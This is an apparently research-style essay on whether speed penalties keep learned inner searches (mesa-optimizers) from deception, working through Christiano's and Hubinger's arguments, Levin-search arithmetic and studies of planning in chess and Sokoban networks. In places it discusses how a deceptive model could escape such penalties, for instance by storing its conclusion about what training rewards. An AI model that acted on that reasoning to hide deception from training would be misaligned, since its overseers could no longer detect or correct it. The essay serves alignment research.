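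Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that look-ahead doesn't always decide the network's move. They read off the move that each layer would output if it were the last, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, look-ahead was working much as usual, but the late layers had replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one.

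Sandmann and his co-authors tested this explanation by adjusting the network's internal values to reduce its bias toward safe moves, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. They note that they ran these causal tests on only one network.

The chess results fit a mix of search and heuristics better than either alone. The circuit in Hubinger's proof runs whatever its search finds, but in the chess network a general preference for safety sometimes overrides a good line of play. Other networks may not need a general algorithm even for tasks that seem to call for one. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

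### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for something like search is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Stored answers and quick rules are therefore less useful, as they are in Vendrov's random mazes.

These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from one move to the next. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a network holds a plan that predicts its actions about 50 moves ahead. At the start of a level, it sometimes moves in circles, which gives it extra computation before it has to commit to a plan, and training rewards this behaviour.

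Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the network's planning method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network computes only nine layers in sequence before each move. Its memory consists of 96 grids, each the size of the board, and 59 of them store paths. A high value on a square in one of these 59 grids might mean that a box on that square will move right.

The network builds its plan as follows:

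1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the target squares.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to continue straight on.
3. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.
4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the others.

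When the researchers erased what the 59 path grids had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path grids chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers had trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the connections that extend paths. They analysed one network in detail and found similar structures in four others.

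By Vendrov's definition this is at least a modest form of search, since the network develops alternatives and keeps the stronger. It can do this despite limits on computation because its memory lets it continue a plan over many moves, and circling gives it more time. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that memory would favour mesa-optimizers because it weakens the time limit that a single pass imposes. A designer who wants to discourage inner search with a speed penalty would therefore have to apply it to the computation used over a whole task, not just in each step.

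### Searching for moves and searching for policies

The chess and Sokoban networks count against the broad claim that limited computation leaves only stored answers and simple rules. They are less relevant to the strongest version of Shah's objection, which concerns the fastest possible program. Nobody selected these networks for being as small or fast as possible, and the studies did not test whether the planning would disappear if the networks were retrained under increasingly heavy speed penalties.

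The networks also differ from the search in Hubinger's argument, which is over policies or algorithms, because the chess network finds moves and the Sokoban network finds paths. A path may be long or short, but it does no computing, so it could not check whether training is over. Hubinger and colleagues define mesa-optimizers to include systems that search over plans, so these networks may count as mesa-optimizers without being examples of the circuit in his proof.

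The mail program more closely resembles networks that learn from examples in their input, for instance by fitting a line to a set of points and using it to predict the next one. Jenner and colleagues mention a long line of work on such networks and regard it as quite distinct from look-ahead. While running, these networks do produce a rule for making predictions, which can be simple or complicated, fast or slow.

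## The argument that inner search cares more about speed than the outer learner does

Hubinger and Shah both discuss an outer learner that penalizes running time heavily. Christiano considers one that gives running time only a little weight, and concludes that it may select a program whose inner search gives running time more weight than the outer learner does. This seems to contradict Hubinger's claim that fast searches favour simple solutions, although the two claims can be reconciled.

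### When a search is shorter than its result

Christiano starts with a property that is easy to state and fairly quick to check. His example concerns a huge network of points joined by lines, which nobody could write out in full but which a short rule describes. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that few lines run between them. A solution is a program that takes a point and returns its group. To test such a program, one can pick lines at random and count how often their two ends fall into different groups. (A real test would also have to make sure that neither group is nearly empty.)

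Suppose a good program for this, M, takes 1,000 bits, while the property takes only 200 bits to state. An outer learner that looks for the shortest adequate program within a generous time limit will probably not select M. Another program can be shorter because it states the property and contains none of M's code. It goes through all programs under some lower time limit, tests each one for the property, and runs the first that passes.

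*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that trying every candidate until one passes is a trivial method that is sure to succeed but takes time exponential in the length of the solution. An outer learner that ignores running time below its limit does not penalize this slowness.

Delegation saves no bits when the property takes more bits to state than the solution does. In the weekday example, the property is "gives the right weekday for these 130 dates". Specifying one weekday out of seven takes about 2.8 bits, so a search program would need at least 365 bits for the 130 weekdays, while the whole calendar formula takes only 45. According to Christiano, this is the traditional situation in machine learning, where a model should be simpler than the data it has to fit. He expects this to change when designers add conditions that are easy to state, such as requiring a model's answers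 to be consistent with one another. The mail program doesn't have this problem either, because it receives the 200 marked messages as input, so they add nothing to its length.

Christiano became interested in the question because of safety proposals that penalize computation to exclude an unwanted kind of policy. He did not feel he understood why such a penalty was reasonable, and thought this simple case might help. He also saw a particular danger when the test is only approximate, presumably because a search through an enormous number of candidates can find one that passes the test without having the property.

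### The 1,000-bit example

His numerical example has an outer learner that does penalize running time, but less than the speed prior does. Under what he calls the "kind-of-speed prior", a program that takes four times as long gets the same penalty as a program that is one bit longer. Each doubling of the running time therefore costs half a bit:

score = length in bits + ½ × log2(running time in steps)

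Lower scores are better. M is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2^2000 steps, which is far beyond any physical computer but keeps the arithmetic simple. Its score is 1,000 + ½ × 2,000 = 2,000 bits.

Levin search would find M in about 2^1000 × 2^2000 = 2^3000 steps. A program that carries out this search and then runs M therefore scores ½ × 3,000 = 1,500 bits, plus its own length. Christiano leaves out that length because he assumes it is small. The outer learner selects this program if it is shorter than 500 bits, including its statement of the property.

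The kind-of-speed prior is less artificial than its name suggests, because it ranks programs in the same order as Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which counts length twice. Levin search counts length only once, so an outer learner with Schmidhuber's prior could delegate to a search that gives more weight to speed than the learner does.

The search gives more weight to speed because it would otherwise take too long. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that any order of searching implies a trade-off between length and running time. Their method starts with a chosen trade-off and uses it to score each step. It runs programs one step at a time, always choosing the step with the best score, so it has to carry out every better-scoring step before it finds a solution. Counting those steps for M gives roughly the following figures, again leaving out the length of the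 search program.

| Weight of log2(running time) in the inner search | Steps before it finds M | Score with the outer learner |
|---|---|---|
| ½, as in the outer learner | 2^4000 | 2,000 |
| 1, as in Levin search | 2^3000 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2^5000 | 2,500 |

With a weight of ½, the search spends nearly all its time on very short programs, running some for almost 2^4000 steps before stopping them. Its score before counting its own length is 2,000, the same as M's, so adding that length makes it worse than M. With a weight of 2, the search stops slow programs early but has to try a huge number of long ones. Brute-force search finishes soonest with a weight of 1, twice the outer learner's weight.

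A search that ranked programs by length alone, with no time limit, might never finish. Sun and colleagues show that their method would then run the first program forever if that program never halted. A search through programs therefore has to take speed into account to some degree.

### A general rule

Christiano gives only examples, but a general rule follows from them with a little algebra. It uses five quantities:

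- L is the length of the solution in bits.
- t is its running time in steps.
- a is the weight that the outer learner gives to log2(running time), which is ½ in the example.
- b describes how quickly the search slows down as solutions get longer. The search needs 2^(bL) × t steps to find a solution of L bits, so b is 1 for brute force and smaller for better searches. The factor t is there because the search has to run its candidates to test them.
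- s is the length of the search program, including its statement of the property.

The outer learner can select either the solution itself or the search, and their scores are

solution: L + a × log2(t)

search: s + a × (bL + log2(t)) = s + abL + a × log2(t)

The last term is the same in both, so the running time of the solution makes no difference to the choice. The search has the better score when

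s < L × (1 − ab)

A search program has some length, so s is positive. The right-hand side must therefore be positive too, which requires a to be less than 1/b.

The logarithm of the search's own running time is bL + log2(t), so the search first reaches the adequate solution for which this sum is smallest. Dividing the sum by b doesn't change the order of the solutions, and it gives

L + (1/b) × log2(t)

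This has the same form as the outer learner's score, but with a weight of 1/b in place of a. Since delegation is worthwhile only when a is less than 1/b, the inner search always gives running time more weight than the outer learner that selected it.

In the 1,000-bit example, a is ½ and b is 1. The rule gives 1,000 × (1 − ½) = 500 bits, which matches the difference between 2,000 and 1,500. The inner search has a weight of 1, the same weight as in the speed prior.

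Christiano's other example uses a better search. Suppose a local search, which improves a candidate through a series of small changes, can find a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps, so b is ½. Even under the ordinary speed prior, where a is 1, the rule gives a saving of 1,000 × (1 − ½) = 500 bits. Christiano likewise scores the search at 500 bits, compared with at least 1,000 for the program it finds. The inner search now has a weight of 2, so each doubling of running time counts as much as two extra bits.

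Applying both searches to M, which runs for 2^2000 steps, combines the two examples. The scores again leave out the length of the search programs.

| Outer learner's weight (a) | M itself | Brute-force search for M | Local search for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (length only) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ (kind-of-speed prior) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 1 (speed prior) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

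When M and a search would otherwise tie, the outer learner chooses M because the search program itself adds length. It therefore stops delegating to brute force at a weight of 1 and to the local search at a weight of 2.

Christiano mentions that a search can also be made faster by running a rough test on many programs and re-examining only the promising ones, if the rough test takes much less time than a reliable one. He doubts this helps if confidence in a result grows only in proportion to the time spent testing.

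### The speed prior as the break-even point

For brute-force search, b is 1, so under the speed prior the saving is L × (1 − 1) = 0, however long the solution is. Each bit of the solution that the search program leaves out doubles the number of candidates it has to try, and the speed prior adds a penalty of exactly one bit for each doubling. Christiano therefore thinks the speed prior's weight on speed is the least an outer learner can reasonably use when the property is simple. With any less, the solution is chosen by an inner search that gives speed more weight anyway.

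The essay *exorcizing the speed prior* reaches the same break-even point and tries to extend it to cleverer searches. It assumes that a search can beat brute force only through built-in knowledge, and that this knowledge takes up as many bits as it saves in the logarithm of search time. Christiano's local search would then have to be at least 500 bits long, which would cancel its advantage. On these assumptions, a daemon that solves a problem by intelligent search can't have more weight under the speed prior than the solution it would find.

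The essay calls the argument "very fake", and a commenter offers solving linear equations as a counterexample. For 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, brute force may have to try 2^1000 combinations. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, removes one unknown at a time and takes roughly a billion (2^30) steps. Storing the answer takes 1,000 bits, whereas elimination takes about 30 bits for its running time plus the length of a program that stays the same however many unknowns there are. The commenter finds the assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general method, but doubts that they are a good model of intelligence.

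The counterexample shows that the speed prior doesn't prevent delegation in general. Christiano says that the best available search sets the limit. If that search has a b of ½, then for long enough solutions every outer learner with a weight below 2 will delegate to it, so the effective weight will be 2 whatever lower weight the designer chose. He suspects that it may not be meaningful to talk about the "simplest" program, or about any preference that gives speed less weight than the best search does.

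He makes a similar argument about length. His example is a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. A program that would take 1,000 characters in an ordinary language takes 10,000 in this one. If an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 3,000 characters, the interpreter and the original program together take only 4,000. An outer learner that measures length in the repetitive language will therefore select a program that switches to the ordinary one. In both cases, the outer learner's preference is unstable because a short program can replace it with a preference that works better.

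Even so, Christiano calls the speed prior's speed penalty very mild, since it depends only on the logarithm of running time. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would complete about 2^85 steps in a year. Among programs that finish within a year on such a machine, running time therefore accounts for at most 85 bits of the score, about as much as 11 characters of code. The speed prior selects mainly for short programs, and an inner search that put the same weight on speed would too.

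With the same limit of 2^85 steps, brute force can never find a solution of more than 85 bits on that machine, and most useful programs are much longer. A practical inner search therefore needs a much smaller b, which gives running time much more weight. If b were 0.01, a search could find a 5,000-bit solution in 2^50 × t steps, and each doubling of the solution's running time would count as much as 100 extra bits. In the mail example, the search would then find a classifier that takes 20,000 steps before one that takes 1,000 only if the slower one were over 400 bits shorter.

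That figure depends on the rule's assumption that only a solution's length and running time determine how soon a search reaches it. This is nearly true of brute-force search, but a local search may reach a long program quickly because the program is near the starting point, and may miss a short, fast one. The rule is therefore least reliable for local search, which would be the most useful kind in practice.

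### Running the inner search directly

A commenter replied to Christiano that the problem might be easy to undo. If the outer learner allows a running time of T, the inner search must give its own candidates a much lower limit, T′, because it must test many of them within T, probably several times each. One could therefore run the inner search and look at what it finds. If it finds another search, that one has a still lower limit, so it takes less time to run. If each limit is at most half the one before, the whole chain takes less than 2T, and it ends with M itself.

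In the 1,000-bit example, the search takes 2^3000 steps and M takes 2^2000, so running M adds practically nothing to the total. An outer learner that tests its candidates by running them must already have run the search to score it, so it would only need to record which program the search selected.

The reply answers Christiano's complaint that the selected program doesn't refer to M. But running the search directly still gives the solution that the search ranks first, which may be faster and longer than the one the outer learner would have ranked first. Christiano hopes for a more thorough remedy, in which the outer learner directly learns what the inner search would have found.

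The reply also works best when every run of the search gives the same result. The mail program finds a different classifier for each person, so there is no single M to extract, and someone would have to inspect each new classifier. In a neural network, they would first have to work out which internal values make up the classifier.

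## When the penalty reaches the found solution

When a program searches once and then uses the found solution n times, a speed penalty applies to

total time = search time + n × (running time of the solution)

The penalty therefore affects the solution only in proportion to the solution's share of the total running time. Suppose the search takes 999,000 steps and the solution runs once, taking 1,000. The solution's share is 0.1%. A version twice as fast saves 500 steps, so if finding it adds more than 500 steps to the search, the whole program becomes slower. If the program uses the solution a million times, the solution's share is 99.9%, and halving its running time nearly halves the total.

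A heavier penalty doesn't change this. An outer learner that penalizes every step ten times as heavily also penalizes the search's steps ten times as heavily, so of two equally long programs, it still picks the one with fewer total steps. The outcome can change if the solution accounts for a different share of the total, or if slow candidates make the search slower.

### Two solutions in a Levin search

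Suppose two programs solve a problem. Solution A has 20 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, while solution B has 25 bits and runs for only 100. Levin search reaches a solution after roughly 2^length times its running time:

A: 2^20 × 1,000 ≈ 1.05 billion steps

B: 2^25 × 100 ≈ 3.36 billion steps

The search stops at A, although B is ten times faster. These figures are estimates, since the exact count depends on how the search divides its time. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an upper bound of twice such an estimate.

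Solomonoff also shows why a search in a hurry should try A before B. He imagines a gambling house where all bets have the same prize but differ in price and in the chance of winning. A gambler who keeps betting until the first win spends least on average by always taking the bet with the highest chance per dollar. A search spends steps instead of dollars, so it should try candidates in order of

(probability that the candidate works) / (time to generate and test it)

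With two candidates, A and B, trying A first saves the time of testing B whenever A works, and the reverse holds for trying B first. A should therefore come first if A's probability times B's time exceeds B's probability times A's time, that is, if A has the higher ratio of probability to time. If each extra bit halves a candidate's probability, B, which is five bits longer, is 32 times less likely to work than A. B takes a tenth as long to test, so A has 3.2 times B's probability of success per step. The rule assumes that the candidates' chances are independent.

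Whether the program should keep searching depends on how often it will use the solution. Continuing to B takes another 2.31 billion steps and saves 900 steps per use, so it reduces the total number of steps only after about 2.6 million uses.

| Number of uses | Total if the search stops at A | Total if it continues to B | A's share of the total if the search stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 billion | 3.36 billion | 0.0001% |
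| 1 million | 2.05 billion | 3.46 billion | 49% |
| 2.6 million | 3.65 billion | 3.62 billion | 71% |
| 100 million | 101 billion | 13.4 billion | 99% |

At a million uses, A accounts for almost half of the total, and stopping at A is still better. Longer solutions need far more uses to reach a similar share. In a brute-force search, the share of an L-bit solution after n uses is n / (2^L + n), whatever its running time, so a 50-bit solution would need about 10^15 uses to make up half of the total.

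### How Hubinger and Christiano can both be right

Hubinger expects a fast inner search to neglect the speed of the solutions it finds, while Christiano expects it to give speed more weight than the outer learner does. Levin search can do either, depending on the outer learner. A third solution, C, illustrates this. It is only 17 bits long but runs for 32,000 steps, so Levin search would need about 4.19 billion steps to reach it. The last three columns score the solutions under different rules, each of which selects the solution with the lowest score.

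| Solution | Length in bits | Steps | Length + ½ × log2(steps) | Length + log2(steps) | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 17 | 32,000 | 24.5 | 32.0 | 32,017 |
| A | 20 | 1,000 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 1,020 |
| B | 25 | 100 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 125 |

If the outer learner chose among the solutions directly, it would select C under a lax penalty of half a bit per doubling of running time, and B under a penalty of one bit per step. Levin search counts each doubling as one bit and stops at A in both cases. A is 32 times faster than C but ten times slower than B.

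With solutions this short, the lax outer learner would not really delegate, because the search program would have to fit into fewer than ten bits. Adding 1,000 bits to each solution makes room for a search program of about 500 bits and leaves all three rankings unchanged.

The two outer learners also have different reasons to delegate. In Christiano's example, the outer learner could have selected a solution itself but delegates to reduce length. As Shah objected, an outer learner that penalizes each step by one bit would never prefer a billion-step search to a solution it could select directly. It delegates only when no single solution is enough, as in the mail program, and Christiano's comparison between the search and its result doesn't apply there. So the cases that worry Hubinger aren't covered by the rule derived from Christiano's examples, that the inner search always gives running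 time more weight than the outer learner does.

This applies to Levin search, which is only one kind of inner search. But it means that the claim that the inner search favours simple solutions and the claim that it gives more weight to speed compare it with different outer learners, so someone can accept both.

### How long a search should go on

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how long to deliberate before acting when deliberation carries a penalty. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) presents a version in which a decision maker has to choose one of several options and can first run computations, such as simulated games, to learn about how good each option is. Each computation carries the same penalty, c, and the aim is to get the best result after subtracting all the penalties.

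Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the average number of computations under the best policy:

average number of computations ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The value of perfect information is how much the decision maker could expect to gain from learning, for free, exactly how good every option is. No sensible policy spends more than that on average.

Once a search has found solution A, a faster solution can save at most the 1,000 steps that A takes per use. If the program will use the solution once, the best policy therefore spends at most 1,000 more steps on average looking for a faster one, even after a search of a billion steps. With n uses, the limit is 1,000 × n. In general, it's never worth spending more time on average improving a solution than it would take to use the current one for all the planned uses.

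The limit applies to the average number of simulations, not to the number in each case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between one option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds, with equal odds. Whenever simulations of the uncertain option have produced as many successes as failures, the decision maker's beliefs are back where they started. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the best policy then keeps simulating, so a run can be any length, though long runs are exponentially unlikely. Some other problems have a firm limit. If the uncertain option could have any success rate from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and each simulation carries a penalty of 0.001 (with success worth 1), the best policy never runs more than 247 simulations.

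An imperfectly trained program may fall short of the best policy. Hay and colleagues also examine a short-sighted rule that considers only whether the benefit of one more computation would outweigh the penalty for it. This rule tends to stop the search too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. An inner search that followed such a rule might stay with A even if the program would use the solution many millions of times.

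### Reuse and storage

In the mail program, the faster classifier saved 19,000 steps per message but took 29 million more steps to find, so searching for it reduces the total number of steps only after about 1,530 messages. Many people receive that many within a few months. But the program as described repeats its search from the 200 marked messages each time a new message arrives, so it uses each classifier on only one message, and n is always 1.

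A program has to store its solution between runs to reuse it. Storage can also shorten later searches. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) extends Levin search to a sequence of tasks, so that programs for new tasks can build on solutions to earlier ones. Suppose code from earlier tasks shortens both A and B by 15 bits. The search then reaches A after 32,000 steps and B after 102,400, and continuing to B saves steps overall after 79 uses instead of 2.6 million.

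Memory exposes a slow solution to the penalty over many uses, but it also lets the solution avoid repeating its slowest reasoning. As Hubinger mentions in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, if a deceptive model can store its conclusion about what training rewards, the penalty falls only on looking it up.

### What slow candidates cost the search

A solution's running time can affect the total during the search as well as during use, because slow candidates take longer to test. When the program uses the solution once, this is the only reason Levin search counts running time.

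In metareasoning, this effect is usually absent. As Hay and colleagues point out, simulating a bad move generally takes as much computation as simulating a good one. The effect could also be absent from an inner search that judged candidates from their text, without running them. If every test takes 1,000 steps, however fast the candidate is, the search still reaches A after 1.05 billion steps but now needs 33.6 billion to reach B. Continuing to B then saves time overall only after about 36 million uses. The same happens if generating a candidate takes far longer than running it.

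More thorough testing doesn't make the search favour B either. If the search runs each candidate on 200 examples, every test takes 200 times as long, and A still comes first by the same factor of 3.2. Continuing to B would then reduce the total time only if the solution were used about 510 million times, because the longer search makes running the solution a smaller share of that total.

Built-in knowledge can have the opposite effect. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* argues that a key role of learning is to reduce the time a system needs to solve new tasks. In a search as good as Christiano's local search, each extra bit multiplies the search time by 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. The search then needs about 1.02 million steps to reach A and 580,000 to reach B, so it finds B, the faster solution, first. This holds whenever the factor per bit is below about 1.58.

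In Solomonoff's rule, a candidate's probability can reflect anything known about the problem, not just the candidate's length. B would come first if this knowledge raised its probability of working, relative to A's, to more than 3.2 times what their lengths alone suggest. But the knowledge could equally favor A. An outer learner that penalizes total time rewards whatever ends the search sooner, which may not be knowledge about fast solutions.

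### Time limits on candidates

Stopping every candidate after 500 steps would make the inner search respect speed, since it couldn't find A and would continue until it reached B. But an outer learner that penalizes total time has no reason to select a search with this limit, because the search without it ends after 1.05 billion steps and uses less time overall.

The limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the structure of a neural network. In Vendrov's example, a network can run at most 50 steps in sequence, so an inner search that uses 30 of them leaves only 20 for running the solution it finds.

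A limit on the whole program doesn't necessarily favour the faster solution. With about a billion steps (2^30) in total, a search could give each of the roughly one million 20-bit programs about 1,000 steps, just enough for A. If it tried all 25-bit programs instead, each could get only 32 steps, too few for B. A looser limit could leave time to spare after the search has found A. Solomonoff discusses searches that have a fixed time to find the best solution they can, like engineers who have six months to design a car as cheaply as possible. Such a search would use the spare time to look for a faster solution only if its measure of "best" included speed.

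Levin search sets each program's time limit by its length alone, but a search can also adjust these limits as it runs. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff describes two such adjustments for searches that look for a program to reproduce a string of data. The search could reduce a program's share of time if it has printed nothing for a long while, since it's probably stuck in a loop, and increase a program's share each time it prints a correct bit. This would favor a slow program that makes steady progress over one that computes for a long time before its first output, so the search would no longer rank candidates by length and running time alone.

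Any limit the search uses may stop applying once the search ends. A classifier might take fewer than 500 steps on each of the 200 marked messages and then a million on an unusual new one. Unless the program also enforces the limit when it runs the solution, the tests only show that the solution is fast on the test examples.

### Average and worst-case charges

When a program stores its solution, the effect of the speed penalty depends heavily on whether the outer learner applies it to the average run or the slowest one. Suppose the program searches during its first run and then uses the solution in ten million runs, including the first.

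| Charge | The search stops at A | The search continues to B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 1,105 | 436 |
| Steps in the slowest run | 1.05 billion | 3.36 billion |

A penalty on the average run time favours B, but a penalty on the slowest run favours A, no matter how often the program uses the solution later. The second penalty depends only on the first run, where nearly all the time goes into searching.

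A penalty on worst-case running time can also let a found solution run for a long time without adding to the penalty. If one task requires a search of 3.36 billion steps and the search on another ends after 1.05 billion, the solution found on the second task could run for another two billion steps without increasing the penalty.

A penalty on average running time counts this extra time, but only in proportion to how often the task occurs. If a task makes up one in a thousand runs, a solution that wastes a million steps on it adds only 1,000 steps to the average. Hubinger's proof requires deceptive behaviour on only one task, so this penalty may be weakest in the cases that the proof relies on.

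### Circuits

A circuit that searches needs separate gates for each candidate it tests, and more gates to run the one it chooses. This second group must be large enough to run the slowest solution the search might find, and all of its gates count toward the circuit's size even if the chosen solution doesn't use them.

If these gates can run programs of up to 1,000 steps, the circuit is the same size whether its search returns A or B, so the size penalty does not favor B. This matters especially for the circuit in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which handles a set of tasks. If one task needs a solution with 1,000 steps, the solutions to all the other tasks can use up to 1,000 steps without adding a gate.

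The penalty can still favour a circuit that runs only fast programs, because it would need fewer gates to test each candidate. Whether this saving outweighs the extra candidates depends on how the number of gates grows with running time. If it grows in proportion, the comparison is the same as in Levin search and the circuit for A is smaller. A simple way to turn a program into a circuit is to build one layer of gates for each step, wide enough for all the memory the program could have used. The number of gates can then grow with the square of the running time. With that growth, testing candidates until A would take about 1.05 trillion gates and testing them until B about 336 billion, so the circuit for B would be smaller. But more efficient constructions come much closer to proportional growth, and the smallest circuit would presumably use one of those.

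A penalty on depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, has a very different effect, because a circuit can test all its candidates in parallel. For A, the circuit needs a depth of about 1,000 to run the tests, a few dozen layers to pick the winner, and another 1,000 to run it. For B, it needs a little over 200 in total. The search adds almost no depth beyond that of one test, so the penalty reaches the found solution nearly in full, at least for the task that determines the circuit's depth.

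This measure ignores the number of gates, which runs into the billions. A commenter under *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggested a more realistic measure of speed, in which gates take up space and signals take time to travel along wires. Suppose, very optimistically, that each step of a program takes one gate and that a signal travels one gate's width per unit of time. The billion gates for A would fill a cube about 1,000 gates wide, and the 3.4 billion for B a cube about 1,500 wide. If we add the time for a signal to cross the cube once to the circuit's depth, A takes about 3,000 units of time and B about 1,700. B is still faster, but by a factor of less than two instead of nine.

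## What trained systems show about the solutions they find

A direct test would train the same kind of network several times, with a heavier penalty on total running time each time, on tasks that both a slow rule and a fast rule can solve. It would then measure the running time of the rule that each network's inner search finds. No well-known experiment has done both steps. One practical difficulty is that an ordinary network carries out the same operations whichever rule it is applying, so the rule has no running time of its own to measure.

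The evidence from trained systems is indirect, and much of it concerns simplicity rather than speed. It comes from studies of which rules networks learn when several fit the data, how quickly their internal searches work, and how the results of a learned training procedure depend on what its designers score.

### Simple rules from examples in the input

The best-studied inner learners are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer given a few examples of a task and one new case can often work out the rule without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. The parameters hold the learning procedure, and the rule exists only in the network's internal values while it processes the input.

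Ordinary training doesn't ask for simple rules. It scores how well the network predicts each item from the items before it. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that this score is also the length of a compressed message. If the items are yes-or-no labels, the length is

total bits = sum over all labels of −log2(probability the learner gave that label after seeing the earlier ones)

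A learner that guesses at even odds until it is certain of the rule incurs a loss of one bit per guess. If it needs two examples, the total is 2 bits, and if it needs nine, the total is 9. The rules that a learner can identify from few examples are generally the simple ones, so training on this loss favours learners that turn to simple rules first.

To test this, Elmoznino and his co-authors trained a second set of transformers that were scored instead on giving the label of an example already in the input. These networks gained nothing from finding a rule that also worked on new cases. Both sets had to compress the examples into a short summary, so they could not simply copy the label. The tasks were linear functions of three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and a version of the game Mastermind, in which a player infers a hidden eight-digit code from feedback on guesses.

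With many examples in the input, the two sets of networks were equally accurate on new cases. With few examples, the networks trained to predict new labels were more accurate on all three tasks, by a larger margin on the harder ones. For example, when fitting curves to 15 noisy points, the networks trained to predict old labels produced high-degree curves that followed the noise, while those trained to predict new labels produced simpler curves close to the true one.

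So changing the outer learner's score changed the kind of solution the inner learner found. This worked because the score depends on the found solution's predictions, and overly complicated rules predict new cases badly. A slow rule that makes the same predictions as a fast one gets the same score, so this mechanism doesn't favor faster rules.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave transformers a more exact choice between a simple and a complex rule by training them on random sequences of symbols. In half of the sequences, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the symbol before it, and in the other half on the last three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce any one-symbol rule by ignoring the two earlier symbols, so a network could use three-symbol rules for everything. But the trained networks predicted the next symbol from statistics on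 the last symbol alone in the simple sequences and on the last three in the complex ones.

They found the same preference in linear regression, where the network must estimate how much each feature of an input contributes to a number. In half of the training tasks all 20 features mattered, and in the other half only the first ten did. When the researchers gave a network 15 examples of a ten-feature task, a ten-feature formula and a 20-feature formula could both fit the examples exactly, but they gave different predictions for new inputs. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the ten-feature formula.

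Deora and colleagues explain the preference with a standard calculation in probability theory. For a sequence of T symbols, the evidence for a kind of rule is approximately

evidence in bits = quality of fit − ½ × (number of free probabilities) × log2(T)

With three possible symbols, the simple kind of rule has 6 free probabilities and the complex kind has 54. In a sequence of 4,096 symbols, each free probability adds 6 bits to a kind's handicap, so the complex kind starts 288 bits behind. If a simple rule produced the sequence, both kinds fit about equally well and the simple one wins. If a complex rule produced it, the complex kind's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the sequence's length while its handicap grows only with the logarithm of that length, so the complex kind wins once the sequence is long enough. The handicap arises without anyone programming it into the network, because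 a more flexible kind of rule spreads its probability over more possible sequences.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. They showed it strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". On new strings where the rules disagreed, its answers matched the copying rule. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule. The test was fairly small, with 50 prompts for each comparison, and the tasks were artificial.

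These studies support Hubinger's expectation that inner learners tend towards simple solutions, but they can't show whether the learners neglect speed. In each comparison, the simpler rule would also take less work on an ordinary computer. Copying one bit takes less work than counting three, 10 features take fewer multiplications than 20, and a curve of low degree has fewer terms. To separate a preference for simplicity from a preference for speed, an experiment would need a case where the simpler rule is slower. For example, counting days to find a weekday is a shorter rule than the calendar formula but about a thousand times slower.

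### Where the preference comes from

In the study by Deora and colleagues, transformers preferred simple rules only if their training had included simple tasks. Networks trained only on complex sequences used statistics of three symbols even on simple sequences. Similarly, networks trained only on regression tasks that involved all the features kept using all of them even on simpler ones.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had already given a theory that predicts this. They consider a learner trained on tasks drawn from some distribution and scored on its predictions. If training works perfectly, the learner behaves as if it gave each rule a weight of

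weight = (share of training tasks that follow the rule) × (probability the rule gives to the examples seen so far)

The first factor is the learner's prior, which Ortega and colleagues also treat as its measure of simplicity. A rule behind one training task in eight counts as 3 bits long, and a rule behind one in 64 as 6 bits, whatever their length as computer programs. They illustrate the need for such a prior with the series 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people continue it with 5, but the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 produces the same four numbers and then 29. By their theory, a learner trained mostly on such polynomials would be right to consider 29.

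The formula doesn't include running time. Suppose in the mail example one person in eight judges junk by a rule that takes 20,000 steps to apply, and one in 64 by a rule that takes 1,000. If both rules fit the marked messages equally well, the ideal learner gives the slow rule eight times as much weight. If the shares were reversed, it would favour the fast rule just as strongly, without any speed penalty.

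The same shares can affect how long a search takes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves that, in an ideal search over all programs, each bit saved in describing a solution halves the time needed to find it. If training shortens the slow rule's description by 3 bits, the search finds it in an eighth of the time.

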